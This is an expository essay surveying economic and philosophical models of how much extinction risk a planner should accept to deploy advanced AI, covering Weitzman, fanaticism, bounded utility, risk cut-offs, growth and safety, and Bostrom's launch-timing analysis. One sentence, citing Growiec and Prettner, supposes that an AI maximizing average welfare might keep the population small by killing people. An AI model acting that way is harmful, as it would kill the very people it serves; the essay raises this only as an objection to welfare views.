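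Weitzman expects fat tails because nobody has seen enough extreme disasters to know how likely they are. Even if the logarithm of future consumption follows a bell curve, people have to estimate the width of that curve from limited data. Allowing for errors in the estimate produces a distribution with fatter tails, called Student's t. Far enough along the tail, a further halving of consumption is almost as likely as the last one, while the loss still doubles. More data move this point further out but never remove it. (Formally, the theorem concerns the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption, which becomes infinite. With γ above 1, so does the expected loss of welfare.)

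Weitzman named runaway computer systems among the other dangers the theorem might apply to. But the economic models of AI do not depend on the theorem, because extinction in those models is a finite loss. In Jones's one-off model with γ at 2, the safe future is worth 325 units per person, so a one-in-a-million chance of losing it is an expected loss of 0.000325 units per person. The Australian Treasury lecture points out that Jones's later case for spending heavily on AI safety does not rely on the theorem either.

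The economic models of AI also assume that AI never makes people poorer. If it could, the infinity might return. With γ at 2 and ū at 7, flow utility is 6 today but −93 for someone living on 1% of today's consumption. By this formula, becoming that poor would be more than 16 times as bad as dying, and the loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

### Replacing infinity with a value of life

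Weitzman removed the infinity by assuming that people die if consumption falls below a certain level, and by setting the utility of death at zero. Growiec and Prettner's utility function has the same form, with subsistence as the cut-off. Weitzman derived his cut-off from λ, the value of a statistical life divided by annual consumption, which is roughly 100. When γ is 2, people die if consumption falls to 1/(1 + λ) of today's level, or about 1%.

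Weitzman thought that λ should be much higher for a whole civilization, though he could not say by how much. When γ is 2, the share of consumption worth giving up to avoid a probability q of catastrophe is qλ/(1 + qλ). For a 0.5% chance of the end of all life, this share rises from 33% if λ is 100 to 83% if it is 1,000 and 98% if it is 10,000.

In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) developed the point by imagining an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, they should pay even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought this unrealistic, because societies tolerate tiny risks of ruin when prevention would be extremely expensive.

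He also looked for fat tails in the economic history of 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Collapses were common, and output per person fell by more than half in about 1% of the observations. But the worst collapses were rare enough that, in his simplified version of the theorem, γ would have to be about 4 or more to produce an infinite result. This is weak evidence about extinction because every country in the data had survivors.

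Weitzman agreed in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid a catastrophe, but he argued that any cap replaces infinity with a large number that depends on the cap. The AI models support his argument, since their thresholds depend heavily on the value given to a life-year even though the loss from extinction is finite.

### From a sure thing to an almost hopeless gamble

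Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of huge outcomes decide a choice. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* defines it as the view that for any guaranteed good, and any probability however small, some prize is so large that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than the guarantee. Ranking options by expected value leads to this view if value has no upper limit. A one-in-a-trillion chance of saving two trillion lives saves two lives on average, so it ranks above saving one life for certain.

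People can also arrive at fanaticism without calculating expected values. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9% chance of working, which looks like an excellent trade. He then offers a hundred years at 99.8%, and keeps making offers that multiply the years by ten and cut the probability by a thousandth of its current value. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night with a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a one in 10^21 chance of working.

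Avoiding this result requires rejecting one of two assumptions. The first is that a large enough increase in the prize always makes up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. Beckstead and Thomas call people who reject this assumption "timid". The second is transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who rejects transitivity could approve of each of the 50,000 trades and still prefer the original ticket to the last one. People who accept both assumptions are fanatical, or "reckless" in Beckstead and Thomas's terms.

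The planner could face a similar series of trades. Suppose each new generation of AI multiplied total welfare by ten and carried a 0.1% risk of extinction. The planner would accept any risk below 90% for a tenfold gain, and so would deploy every time. After 10,000 generations, the chance that humanity had survived would be about 1 in 22,000.

In Jones's model with γ at 2, growth in consumption could never lead the planner this far, because even infinite consumption would not justify a total risk above 7.1%. This planner is timid about consumption and would turn down an infinite amount of it to avoid a small increase in risk. With logarithmic utility, the planner is fanatical about consumption and would accept any risk short of certain extinction for a large enough increase in it.

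Bostrom's argument for putting safety ahead of speed comes from the opposite attitude, that the planner should give up a sure benefit now for a slightly better chance of an enormous future. A very low threshold can therefore come from either timidity about wealth or fanaticism about the number of future lives, and an objection to one does not apply to the other.

### What each attitude costs

Timidity about wealth is easy to defend, because an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich. It is harder to believe that extra happy years or lives stop mattering once there are enough of them. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a fair coin gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second gamble gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10^10 years are already close enough to the ceiling on value, the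 extra second of misery outweighs all the extra happy years, and the first gamble is better.

Fanaticism also has strange results. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so a fanatical planner who maximized expected value would consider a ticket better than every possible prize, and would trade any prize won for a new ticket. Beckstead and Thomas show that fanatics who do not use expected value face lotteries of the same kind, unless they give up the principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if its outcome is never worse. Fanatics also have to prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward that is certain.

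Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is still the better choice, partly because people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. He admits that the argument from a series of small trades may not persuade everyone, since some people would rather refuse one of the trades than accept the conclusion. His other arguments concern what people who reject fanaticism must believe instead.

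### A ceiling on total welfare

The planner could avoid fanaticism by capping the value of total welfare as well as each person's flow utility, which would limit the influence of unlikely but enormous futures. In the earlier example, where AI adds 5 units of welfare to a 1,000-year future worth 1,000 units, a 1% chance that the future will last a million years cut p* from 0.5% to 0.05%. If welfare beyond 10,000 units doesn't count, the million-year future is worth only ten times as much as the ordinary one, and p* rises back to 0.45%.

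The ceiling also limits how much risk an enormous gain can justify. If successful AI made the 1,000-year future a million times as valuable, the planner would accept a 99.9999% risk of extinction without the ceiling but only a 90% risk with it.

But if the million-year future were certain, the ceiling would make the planner more cautious. The safe path would reach 10,000 units anyway, so AI's extra 5 units would be worth nothing and the planner would refuse any risk. A smoother ceiling would also make the planner more cautious, but less abruptly.

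A ceiling also makes choices depend on how large the stakes are. With a limit of 10,000, the planner prefers a 90% chance of 2,000 units to a certain 1,000, but prefers a certain 10,000 to a 90% chance of 20,000. Wilkinson finds it highly plausible that multiplying every outcome by the same amount should not change the ranking. He argues that people who deny fanaticism must either give up this principle or let tiny differences between gambles have absurdly large effects.

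The planner's decision may also depend on events that nobody can influence. Suppose the ceiling of 10,000 applies to all welfare that has ever existed. If past lives contributed 5,000 units, p* for the 1,000-year future is still 0.5%. If they contributed 9,500, the safe path will reach the ceiling by itself, and the planner should refuse any risk. The planner would therefore need to know how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding about AI. Wilkinson develops an objection of this kind from an argument by Parfit. Leaving out the past would not remove the problem, because the welfare of people alive now on distant planets would affect the decision in the same way.

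### Ignoring very small probabilities

The planner could instead treat any probability below some cut-off as zero. Wilkinson discusses two arguments for this. The philosopher Nicholas Smith points out that people cannot calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so a practical rule has to tolerate small errors, including errors about whether a probability is zero. Bradley Monton, another philosopher, argues that because people live only once, they have little reason to take long shots that would be worthwhile only if repeated an enormous number of times.

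Wilkinson answers Smith that the cut-off itself would have to tolerate small errors. If people may ignore probabilities below one in a million, they may also ignore those below two in a million, then three in a million, until they may ignore everything. He answers Monton that many people make moral decisions, so good and bad luck can average out across them. This second answer fails for human extinction, because the first loss leaves no later decisions to offset it, but that is hardly a reason to ignore the risk. Weitzman adds that being unsure of a small probability doesn't justify setting it to exactly zero.

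A planner who ignores probabilities below one in 5,000, or 0.02%, would deploy AI with an extinction risk of one in 10,000, even if p* were one in 87,000, as in Growiec and Prettner's model with γ at 2. That risk is ten times as large as the 1-in-100,000 risks that people pay to reduce. Those payments are part of the evidence for the value of a life-year, so a planner who ignores such small risks can't also rely on that evidence.

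The answer may also depend on how the planner describes the danger. A 0.1% risk of extinction might consist of ten different ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a probability of 0.01%. With a cut-off of 0.02%, a planner who considered them separately would ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, tail discounting, in which the planner looks at the chance of an outcome at least this bad, so the ten dangers count as a single 0.1% risk. But the decision can still change sharply at the cut-off. The planner would deploy for any benefit, however trivial, at a risk of 0.0199%, while at 0.0201% the loss of the whole future could decide the matter.

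### A thousand small risks

Risks that look negligible separately can add up. Suppose a developer releases 1,000 AI systems one after another, each with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of causing extinction. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.9999^1000 = 9.5%

A planner with a cut-off of one in 5,000 would approve every release, but the combined risk of the releases is higher than the 7.1% that Jones's planner with γ = 2 would accept in exchange for infinite consumption.

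A planner who maximizes expected welfare might also approve all 1,000 releases, but only if each raised total welfare by at least 0.01%. Those gains would compound to 10.5%, just enough to offset the 9.5% risk. The planner with a cut-off would approve them even if each raised welfare by 0.0001%, for a total gain of only 0.1%.

The cut-off also gives developers a reason to divide a project into smaller steps. The planner might refuse a single release with a 0.1% risk but approve the same system in ten stages at 0.01% each. Applying the cut-off to the whole programme would prevent this, but three such releases would together exceed 0.02%, so the planner could rarely ignore any risk. A continuing risk adds up in the same way, and 0.01% a year comes to 9.5% over a thousand years.

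### A tiny chance of a far larger future

Enormous stakes can favour deployment just as strongly as refusal. Suppose AI brings a probability p of extinction and a probability q of a future M times as valuable as the safe one, and otherwise changes nothing. The planner should deploy if

q × (M − 1) ≥ p

If the larger future is a million times as valuable, a chance of slightly more than one in ten million of reaching it is enough to justify a 10% risk of extinction. A one-in-a-trillion chance of a future a trillion times as valuable justifies a 99% risk.

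The safe path might lead to the same enormous future. If that future is valuable enough to dominate the calculation, a fanatical planner cares only about the chance of reaching it. Let that chance be q0 on the safe path and qA if humanity survives deployment. The refusal threshold is then

p* = 1 − q0/qA

If AI doubles the chance from 1% to 2%, the threshold p* is 50%. If it leaves the chance unchanged, p* is practically zero, and if it lowers the chance, the planner refuses even AI with no extinction risk. Only the ratio matters, so p* is also 50% if AI raises the chance from one in a trillion to two in a trillion, and the planner's decision would then depend entirely on a difference nobody could measure.

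The philosopher Christian Tarsney defends a middle position in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, according to a *Summary* of the paper. He thinks people may reasonably have incomplete preferences, which leave some gambles unranked. The planner would then not have to give tiny probabilities unlimited weight or adopt a rule that always limits their weight. The planner would be free to deploy or refuse when the decision depends on one chance in a trillion, but would have much less freedom when the extinction risk is several percent and the possible gains are of ordinary size.

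## What if AI would lengthen lives or reduce other dangers?

With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 units today and can never be worth more than 7, but this ceiling doesn't limit how many years people live. If AI cured diseases, each extra year of life would add another 6 or 7 units, however many years had come before. Extinction takes away the same kind of years, so Jones describes gains in survival as "in the same units" as existential risk. In his model of a continuing risk, only the total yearly chance of dying matters. If AI added half a percentage point to the yearly risk of extinction and took half a point off ordinary mortality, everyone's chance of surviving the year would stay the same.

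### Halving the death rate

In Jones's one-off model, 1% of people die each year on the safe path, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. Suppose successful AI halves that rate and so doubles life expectancy to 200. Since the death rate is part of the effective discount rate, r falls from 2% to 1.5%. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, total welfare under AI becomes

WA = 7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) = 458

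W0 is still 325, so p* rises from 4.9% to 29%. Jones's results for all three curvatures are:

| Curvature γ | 10% growth, mortality stays at 1% | 10% growth, mortality falls to 0.5% | Infinite consumption, mortality stays at 1% | Infinite consumption, mortality falls to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

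When γ is 2 or 3, almost all of the tolerance for extinction risk comes from the extra years of life. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2%, p* would still be 26% with γ at 2. If people's yearly welfare never changed, p* would be 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, regardless of the curvature or the value of a life-year. Even a smaller medical gain, such as cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.9%, would raise the threshold for 10% growth from 4.9% to 9.7%.

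Jones assumes the same death rate at every age, however, which greatly exaggerates the effect of halving it. In reality, an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so halving it at every age would make a 78-year-old about as safe as a 70-year-old is now, and would add about eight years to life expectancy instead of a hundred. For people to live to 200, AI would have to slow or reverse ageing itself. Curing cancer and heart disease, Jones's examples, would not be enough.

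### Longer lives or more people?

A more patient planner with bounded utility is more cautious about AI if AI doesn't improve survival, but less cautious if it halves mortality. Jones lowers the discount rate to 0.55% on the safe path and 0.05% under AI, which gives the AI future as much weight as 2,000 undiscounted years and the safe future as much as 182. With infinite consumption, the highest extinction risk the planner would accept then rises to 91%, whether γ is 2 or 3. Jones reports very similar results for 10% growth. If both rates were another 0.05 percentage points lower, the AI future would be infinitely valuable, and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction.

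The rate under AI gets so close to zero because the population grows. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population's annual growth rate is permanently half a percentage point higher. After 1,000 years there are 148 times as many people as on the safe path. The planner accepts a 91% risk mainly for the sake of those additional people, and much less because individuals live to 200.

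Jones anticipates this objection with a second example, in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives for a fixed number of years at a constant level of welfare. If AI doubles the length of life, the population doubles and then stops growing. A planner who does not discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50% for this.

This is only a partial defence. It shows that a high threshold does not require endless population growth, but the example produces at most 50%, well short of 91%. With eight extra years on a life of 80, it gives only 9%. If lives lengthen from 100 to 200 years, nobody dies of old age in the first century after deployment, and the population gradually doubles. p* is then 30% at a discount rate of 2%, almost the same as in Jones's baseline, and 49% at a rate of 0.1%. So the result of over 90% depends on permanent population growth,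 but the result of about 30% does not.

If births stay fixed, longer lives mean more people alive at once, and the world needs room for them. If families instead had fewer children as lives grew longer, so that the population stayed the same size, the planner's total would not change and longer lives would not raise the threshold. This planner counts years lived, so one person living for 200 years counts the same as two people living for 100 years each. People alive today have strong reason to care about the difference, and Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence considers the question from their point of view.

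### Pandemics, wars and asteroids

AI might also make humanity as a whole less likely to die out from other causes. Growiec and Prettner suggest that it could design vaccines and antidotes, enforce nuclear disarmament or help people settle other planets. A constant background risk adds to the discount rate, just as mortality does. If AI lowers that risk from m0 to m1 a year and people's yearly welfare stays the same, the threshold is

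p* = 1 − (r + m1)/(r + m0)

where r is the discount rate before the background risk is added. For a planner who does not discount for any other reason, this becomes 1 − m1/m0.

Suppose AI halves a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year. Humanity's expected future doubles from 1,000 years to 2,000. A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of immediate extinction for this gain, because a 50% chance of 2,000 years is worth as much as 1,000 years. If r is 2%, the same improvement justifies a risk of only 2.4%, because most of the additional years are too far ahead to count for much. With 10% growth and a γ of 2, halving the background risk would raise the threshold from 5.0% to 7.3%.

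This result requires the planner to value the lives of people who will exist only if humanity lasts longer. It does not depend on population growth, since the world holds no more people at any one time than it would have anyway.

Growiec and Prettner doubt that this consideration can justify developing AI. They point out that AI might raise the background risk by designing deadly pathogens or making nuclear escalation easier. They also argue that the other dangers are far smaller than the danger from AI. They expect that humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if natural disasters were the only threat. Nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred, but AI whose alignment nobody can guarantee would probably shorten it to decades.

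The argument about size depends on the kind of risk AI poses, and it is decisive if that risk is a continuing one. Leaving aside any gain in consumption, a planner would then accept AI only if it added no more danger each year than it removed, whatever the discount rate. If other causes pose a risk to humanity of 1 in 10,000 a year, even an AI that eliminated them all could add at most the same risk each year.

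The argument fails for a one-off risk and a planner who does not discount, because only the ratio of m1 to m0 matters. Halving a background risk of one in a million a year justifies the same 50% one-off risk as halving a background risk of 0.1% a year. With discounting, the size of the background risk matters again, but even a small one can make a difference. At Growiec and Prettner's baseline, where γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%, halving a background risk of 1 in 10,000 a year would raise their threshold from 0.28% to about 0.45%.

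### Can growth make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, dispute the assumption in most models of the choice that the world would be safe without AI. They argue that if dangerous technologies already exist, further progress can reduce the total risk by bringing technical solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to want more safety.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, works out the mechanism. Suppose the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on the level of technology, which rises steadily. The chance of long-run survival then depends on the total risk over all years. If the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at any speed of progress. If it does eventually fall, faster progress helps because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level. Stopping progress is the worst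 choice, since the present risk then recurs every year forever. Going back would not help either, because a world reset to 1924 again and again would have to survive the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century each time.

In the full model people can also buy safety. The yearly risk is

δ = k × A^α × x^β

where A is the level of technology, k is a constant, and x is the share of potential consumption that people actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending on protection or by leaving dangerous methods unused. In the main simulation α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people still consume the same share, the risk doubles. If instead they keep their consumption where it was, x halves, which divides the risk by four, so overall the risk falls by half.

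A planner who maximizes discounted welfare spends nothing on safety at first. People are poor, so giving up consumption hurts, and the future they would protect is not yet very valuable. Risk therefore rises with technology. Later it becomes worthwhile to consume less than the maximum. From then on, the planner weighs the welfare lost by cutting consumption by 1% against the gain from cutting risk by β%, which gives

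β × δ × V = C^(1−γ)

where C is consumption and V is the value of humanity's future. When γ is above 1, V approaches a ceiling while the right-hand side keeps shrinking, so the risk δ has to shrink too. It falls fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of surviving forever. With γ at 1, V keeps growing and the risk falls too slowly, so catastrophe is certain in the end. With γ below 1, the risk never approaches zero at all. The same curvature that makes Jones's planner refuse AI thus gives a rich society its reason to make itself safe.

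Economists call a rise and fall of this kind a Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern once proposed for inequality. In the simulation γ is 1.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and today's risk is 0.1% a year. The risk peaks around the middle of this century. In the long run the risk falls by 0.4% a year, and consumption grows by only 0.8% a year because people devote a growing share of their capacity to safety. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65%.

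Advancing all technology by ten years at once would raise the chance of long-run survival by only 0.7 percentage points. If deploying AI had the same effect, a planner who cared only about long-run survival would accept a one-off extinction risk of up to 1.1%. If AI immediately removed every other danger, the same planner would accept a risk of up to 35%, because the chance of survival without AI is only 65%.

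A planner who refuses AI is choosing ordinary growth rather than stagnation, and ordinary growth leads to the 65% chance of survival in the simulation, so these results don't show that refusal would be fatal. Refusal looks worse if ordinary growth fades, which Growiec and Prettner consider possible because populations are ageing and research is getting harder. With the simulation's values, technology could grow more slowly than exponentially without making catastrophe certain, but it would still have to grow more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubled.

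The benefit of speed also depends on everything advancing together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve at a pace that doesn't depend on other technology. Speeding up only the other technology can then turn a fair chance of survival into certain catastrophe. AI could easily have this effect if it sped up research on weapons and on AI itself while laws and treaties took as long as before.

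### Danger from the steps themselves

In the model so far, danger comes from having a technology. But it may instead come from developing one, so that each new discovery carries its own risk. The simplest version of this resembles Jones's model of AI. Making discoveries twice as fast doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. Stopping before the dangerous discoveries lowers the total risk, and is always the safest choice if all the danger is of this kind. Slower progress is also safer if doubling the speed more than doubles the yearly risk, for instance because people have no time to learn from mistakes.

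Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies the distinction to AI itself. Each month of using a powerful model carries some danger, and so does each advance to a stronger one. Slowing down adds months of danger from use without changing the danger from the advances. A complete pause removes the danger from advances while it lasts, but the models already in use remain dangerous.

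Safety spending can strengthen the case for speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once people have started to give up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers total risk even if doubling the pace multiplies the yearly danger severalfold. With γ at 1.5 and β at 2, this holds up to a factor of 32. That figure depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once, as monitoring wastewater for new diseases does. But some measures, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for every laboratory. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that they overstate the benefit for this reason, and they call the effect of speed on this kind of danger ambiguous.

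The 2025 version concludes that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. According to a passage quoted by the business newsletter 2PM in *Strategy* (2026), that rate can be finite if faster experimentation is disproportionately dangerous, but it stays above zero as long as existing technology poses any risk. This is a reason to keep growing, but it doesn't show that the best rate is 30% or that AI is a good way to reach it.

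### Is the danger temporary?

The philosopher Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that pessimism about humanity's survival weakens the case for reducing extinction risk, although pessimists usually conclude that reducing it is enormously important. A dangerous future is likely to be short, so there is less to lose. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. Humanity can then expect to last about five more centuries. Removing all the danger from this century would add only one, because the next century would be just as dangerous as before.

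This argument makes AI more acceptable to the planner. With γ at 2, 10% growth and no other discounting, p* is 1.0% if the background risk is 0.2% a year (about 18% a century) and AI leaves it unchanged. If the background risk is one in a million a year, p* is 0.0006%. Someone who believes the world will always be dangerous therefore has reason to tolerate more than a thousand times as much risk from AI as someone who believes it is almost perfectly safe.

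The conclusion changes if the danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level, a view known as the time of perils hypothesis. Surviving this century would then lead to an extremely long future, and even a small risk from AI would threaten all of it. Thorstad thinks the evidence for the hypothesis is weak. According to Riley Harris's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for it. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's first model, from 2020, made risk depend on consumption. The most worrying risks more plausibly come from technology, and becoming richer might do little to reduce them.

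Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers the objection, and it partly does, because in this model technology raises the risk directly. But the answer depends on β being larger than α, which means that safety spending can always outpace the danger from new technology. If it can't, catastrophe is certain unless consumption falls to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that β is larger and do not estimate either number from data. Their model shows how a rich and well-governed society could leave a period of danger behind, but it is much weaker evidence that our society will.

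The other doubtful assumption concerns governance. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the first draft in 2019, one commenter objected that even rich countries may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. A planner with no rivals would not do this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that policy failures could reverse their result, but they think the failures would have to be severe and lasting.

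*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* points out that Thorstad's argument works only if lasting safety is almost impossible. Even a 1% chance that existential risk drops from 20% to 0.01% per century would raise humanity's expected future from 5 centuries to about 105.

Whether a belief in the time of perils favours refusing AI depends on whether AI would help humanity through it. If humanity has an 80% chance of getting through without AI, and successful AI would raise that to 90%, a planner concerned only with the long future would accept an extinction risk from deployment of up to 1 − 0.8/0.9, or about 11%.

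## Whose welfare counts, and is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

Suppose successful AI would give everyone now alive another 400 years instead of 40, at the same quality of life, and would leave later generations as they would have been anyway. A planner who counts only people alive today compares 40 years with a (1 − p) chance of 400, so p* is 1 − 40/400, or 90%. A planner who also counts later generations stands to lose much more from extinction, while the gain from AI is still 360 years for each living person. If the later years at stake come to X for every person alive today, p* is 360/(400 + X):

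| Later years that count, per person alive today | p* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 40 | 82% |
| 400 | 45% |
| 4,000 | 8.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.036% |

The first row is a person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only for people who exist, or will exist whatever the planner chooses. The last is the total view, which counts future people in full, for a population that stays at its present size for a million years. A planner who gave those future people only 1% of full weight would still refuse any risk above 3.5%. (If AI improved their lives too, the threshold would not fall so far.)

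### Total and average welfare

Other views lie between these two. Growiec and Prettner multiply each year's welfare per person by N^ν, where N is the population and ν is a number from 0 to 1. When ν is 1, the planner adds up everyone's welfare, as on the total view. When ν is 0, only the average welfare of the people alive each year matters.

If the population grows at a rate n, N^ν grows at νn, which offsets part of the planner's time preference. The planner can therefore leave population out of the sum and replace ρ with ρ − νn. The next table uses this adjusted rate in Jones's one-off model with 10% growth, assuming that the population grows by 1% a year and that ρ is 1.1%, the average answer in the survey of experts.

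| View | ν | Discount rate | p*, γ = 2 | p*, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.1% | 0.54% | 75% |
| Halfway | 0.5 | 0.6% | 2.5% | 59% |
| Average | 0 | 1.1% | 3.7% | 48% |

Like a lower discount rate, the total view makes the planner more cautious when utility is bounded and less cautious when it is logarithmic. The choice of view hardly matters for an impatient planner. With ρ at 3% and γ at 2, the three thresholds are 4.9%, 5.2% and 5.5%. *The Paradox of Doom* points out that the average view has the lower discount rate if the population shrinks.

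The average view still counts future people, because a year with nobody alive adds nothing to the sum. It differs most from the total view when AI lengthens lives. In Jones's example with a fixed number of births, doubling lifespans doubles the population, and a total-view planner would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve this. An average-view planner would accept no risk, since the people alive in any given year would be no better off.

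Both views also have consequences that few people would welcome. Growiec and Prettner note that an AI maximizing total welfare might create a vast population with lives barely worth living, while an AI maximizing average welfare might keep the population small through birth control or even by killing people.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most detailed case for accepting high risks on behalf of people alive today. He compares developing AI to heart surgery, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette, which people can decline to play. A patient with advanced heart disease might live for several more months without an operation, with a small but rising risk of dying each day. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that humanity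 is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, so that people can expect another 1,400 years. Launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. The general formula is

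p* = 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If life also became twice as good, p* would be 98.6%. If AI added only 20 years and left quality unchanged, it would be 33%.

These figures give a year of life ten centuries from now the same value as next year. With a time preference of ρ, a constant yearly death risk m makes the rest of a person's life worth 1/(ρ + m) years. At 3%, the 40 years without AI are worth 18 years today, and 400 years are worth only 31:

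| Years left with AI | p*, no discounting | p*, 3% discounting | p*, 3% discounting and life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 33% | 15% | 58% |
| 400 | 90% | 41% | 70% |
| 1,400 | 97% | 44% | 72% |

With discounting, even living forever at the same quality of life would justify a risk of no more than 45%. People may also value extra years less once they have many. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. If the value of a life rose only with the square root of its length, the acceptable risk in the example would fall from 90% to 68%.

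Even so, these thresholds are far above 5%, mainly because AI also greatly extends life in these cases. If AI made people richer without extending their lives, a planner who counted only the living would be almost as cautious as Jones's planner. For example, p* is 5.2% with a 2.5% yearly death rate, no time preference, 10% growth and γ = 2.

### When to launch

The planner might wait for safer AI, as a patient might wait for a better surgeon. In the timing model of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, research reduces the risk of catastrophe, p, by a constant proportion k each year, so waiting one more year cuts the risk by about k × p. But waiting also exposes everyone to another year of ordinary mortality, m0. This matters only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is about m0 × (1 − p).

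With m0 at 2.5% and k at 10%, a planner facing a 50% risk gains about 5 percentage points from another year's research and loses 1.25, so waiting is worthwhile. At a 20% risk, the gain and the loss are both 2 points, and it is nearly time to launch. Bostrom's results include these best waiting times:

| Starting risk | Yearly fall in risk | No discounting | 3% discounting | 3% discounting and life twice as good |
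|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | none |
| 50% | 1% | none | 29 years | none |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years | 27 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 16 years | 11 years |

The longest waits occur when the risk is high and falls slowly. If safety improves quickly, a long wait is unnecessary, and if it improves very slowly, waiting often achieves too little to be worthwhile. Discounting lengthens the longest waits because it reduces the value of the extra centuries but barely reduces the weight given to dying soon. However, if life after a successful launch would be much better, impatience can favour launching earlier, since each year of waiting delays the improvement.

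Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once developers have the finished system to study. In his more detailed models, the best policy therefore tends to be moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. A cure for ageing developed without AI would make longer waits more attractive. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer AI would harm them less than waiting ten years does now.

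### The old, the poor and the young

The best date to launch AI differs from person to person. Suppose AI offers everyone 400 years of life and people discount at 3%. Someone with 10 years left to live would accept a 75% risk of extinction, while someone with 60 years left would accept only 30%. People who are poor or unhappy also have less to lose and more to gain from a successful launch.

A planner might give extra weight to those who are worst off, which philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom concludes that this favours an earlier date, because the sick and the old may die before the odds improve. He finds that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average, even though their populations are younger. His argument assumes that the benefits reach everyone. If the new treatments went mostly to the rich, the poor would face the same risk for little benefit.

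The conclusion would reverse on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living much longer adds little. Early deployment would then endanger the young, who have not yet had their 70 years, for the sake of extra years with little value. Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often accompany it. He cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

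### Objections to the surgery comparison

Jan Kulveit objected in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that people want more than years of good life. They want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. A surgical patient can also refuse the operation, whereas here a planner would decide for everyone.

Bostrom replied that he endorses the person-affecting view only as part of a more plausible view. He added that the calculation can inform a choice regardless of who has the right to make it. He expects concern for children, which favours delay, to roughly cancel out concern for elderly parents, which favours haste. But he conceded that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he has not yet done.

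Another commenter argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's survival for a slim chance of immortality. A 3% chance would have been enough if success meant 1,400 years of life. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might live in the distant future, so the person-affecting view is closer to actual policy than full concern for all future people. A third participant defended him by pointing to falling birth rates and to how people spend their money. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring at all, and that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death.

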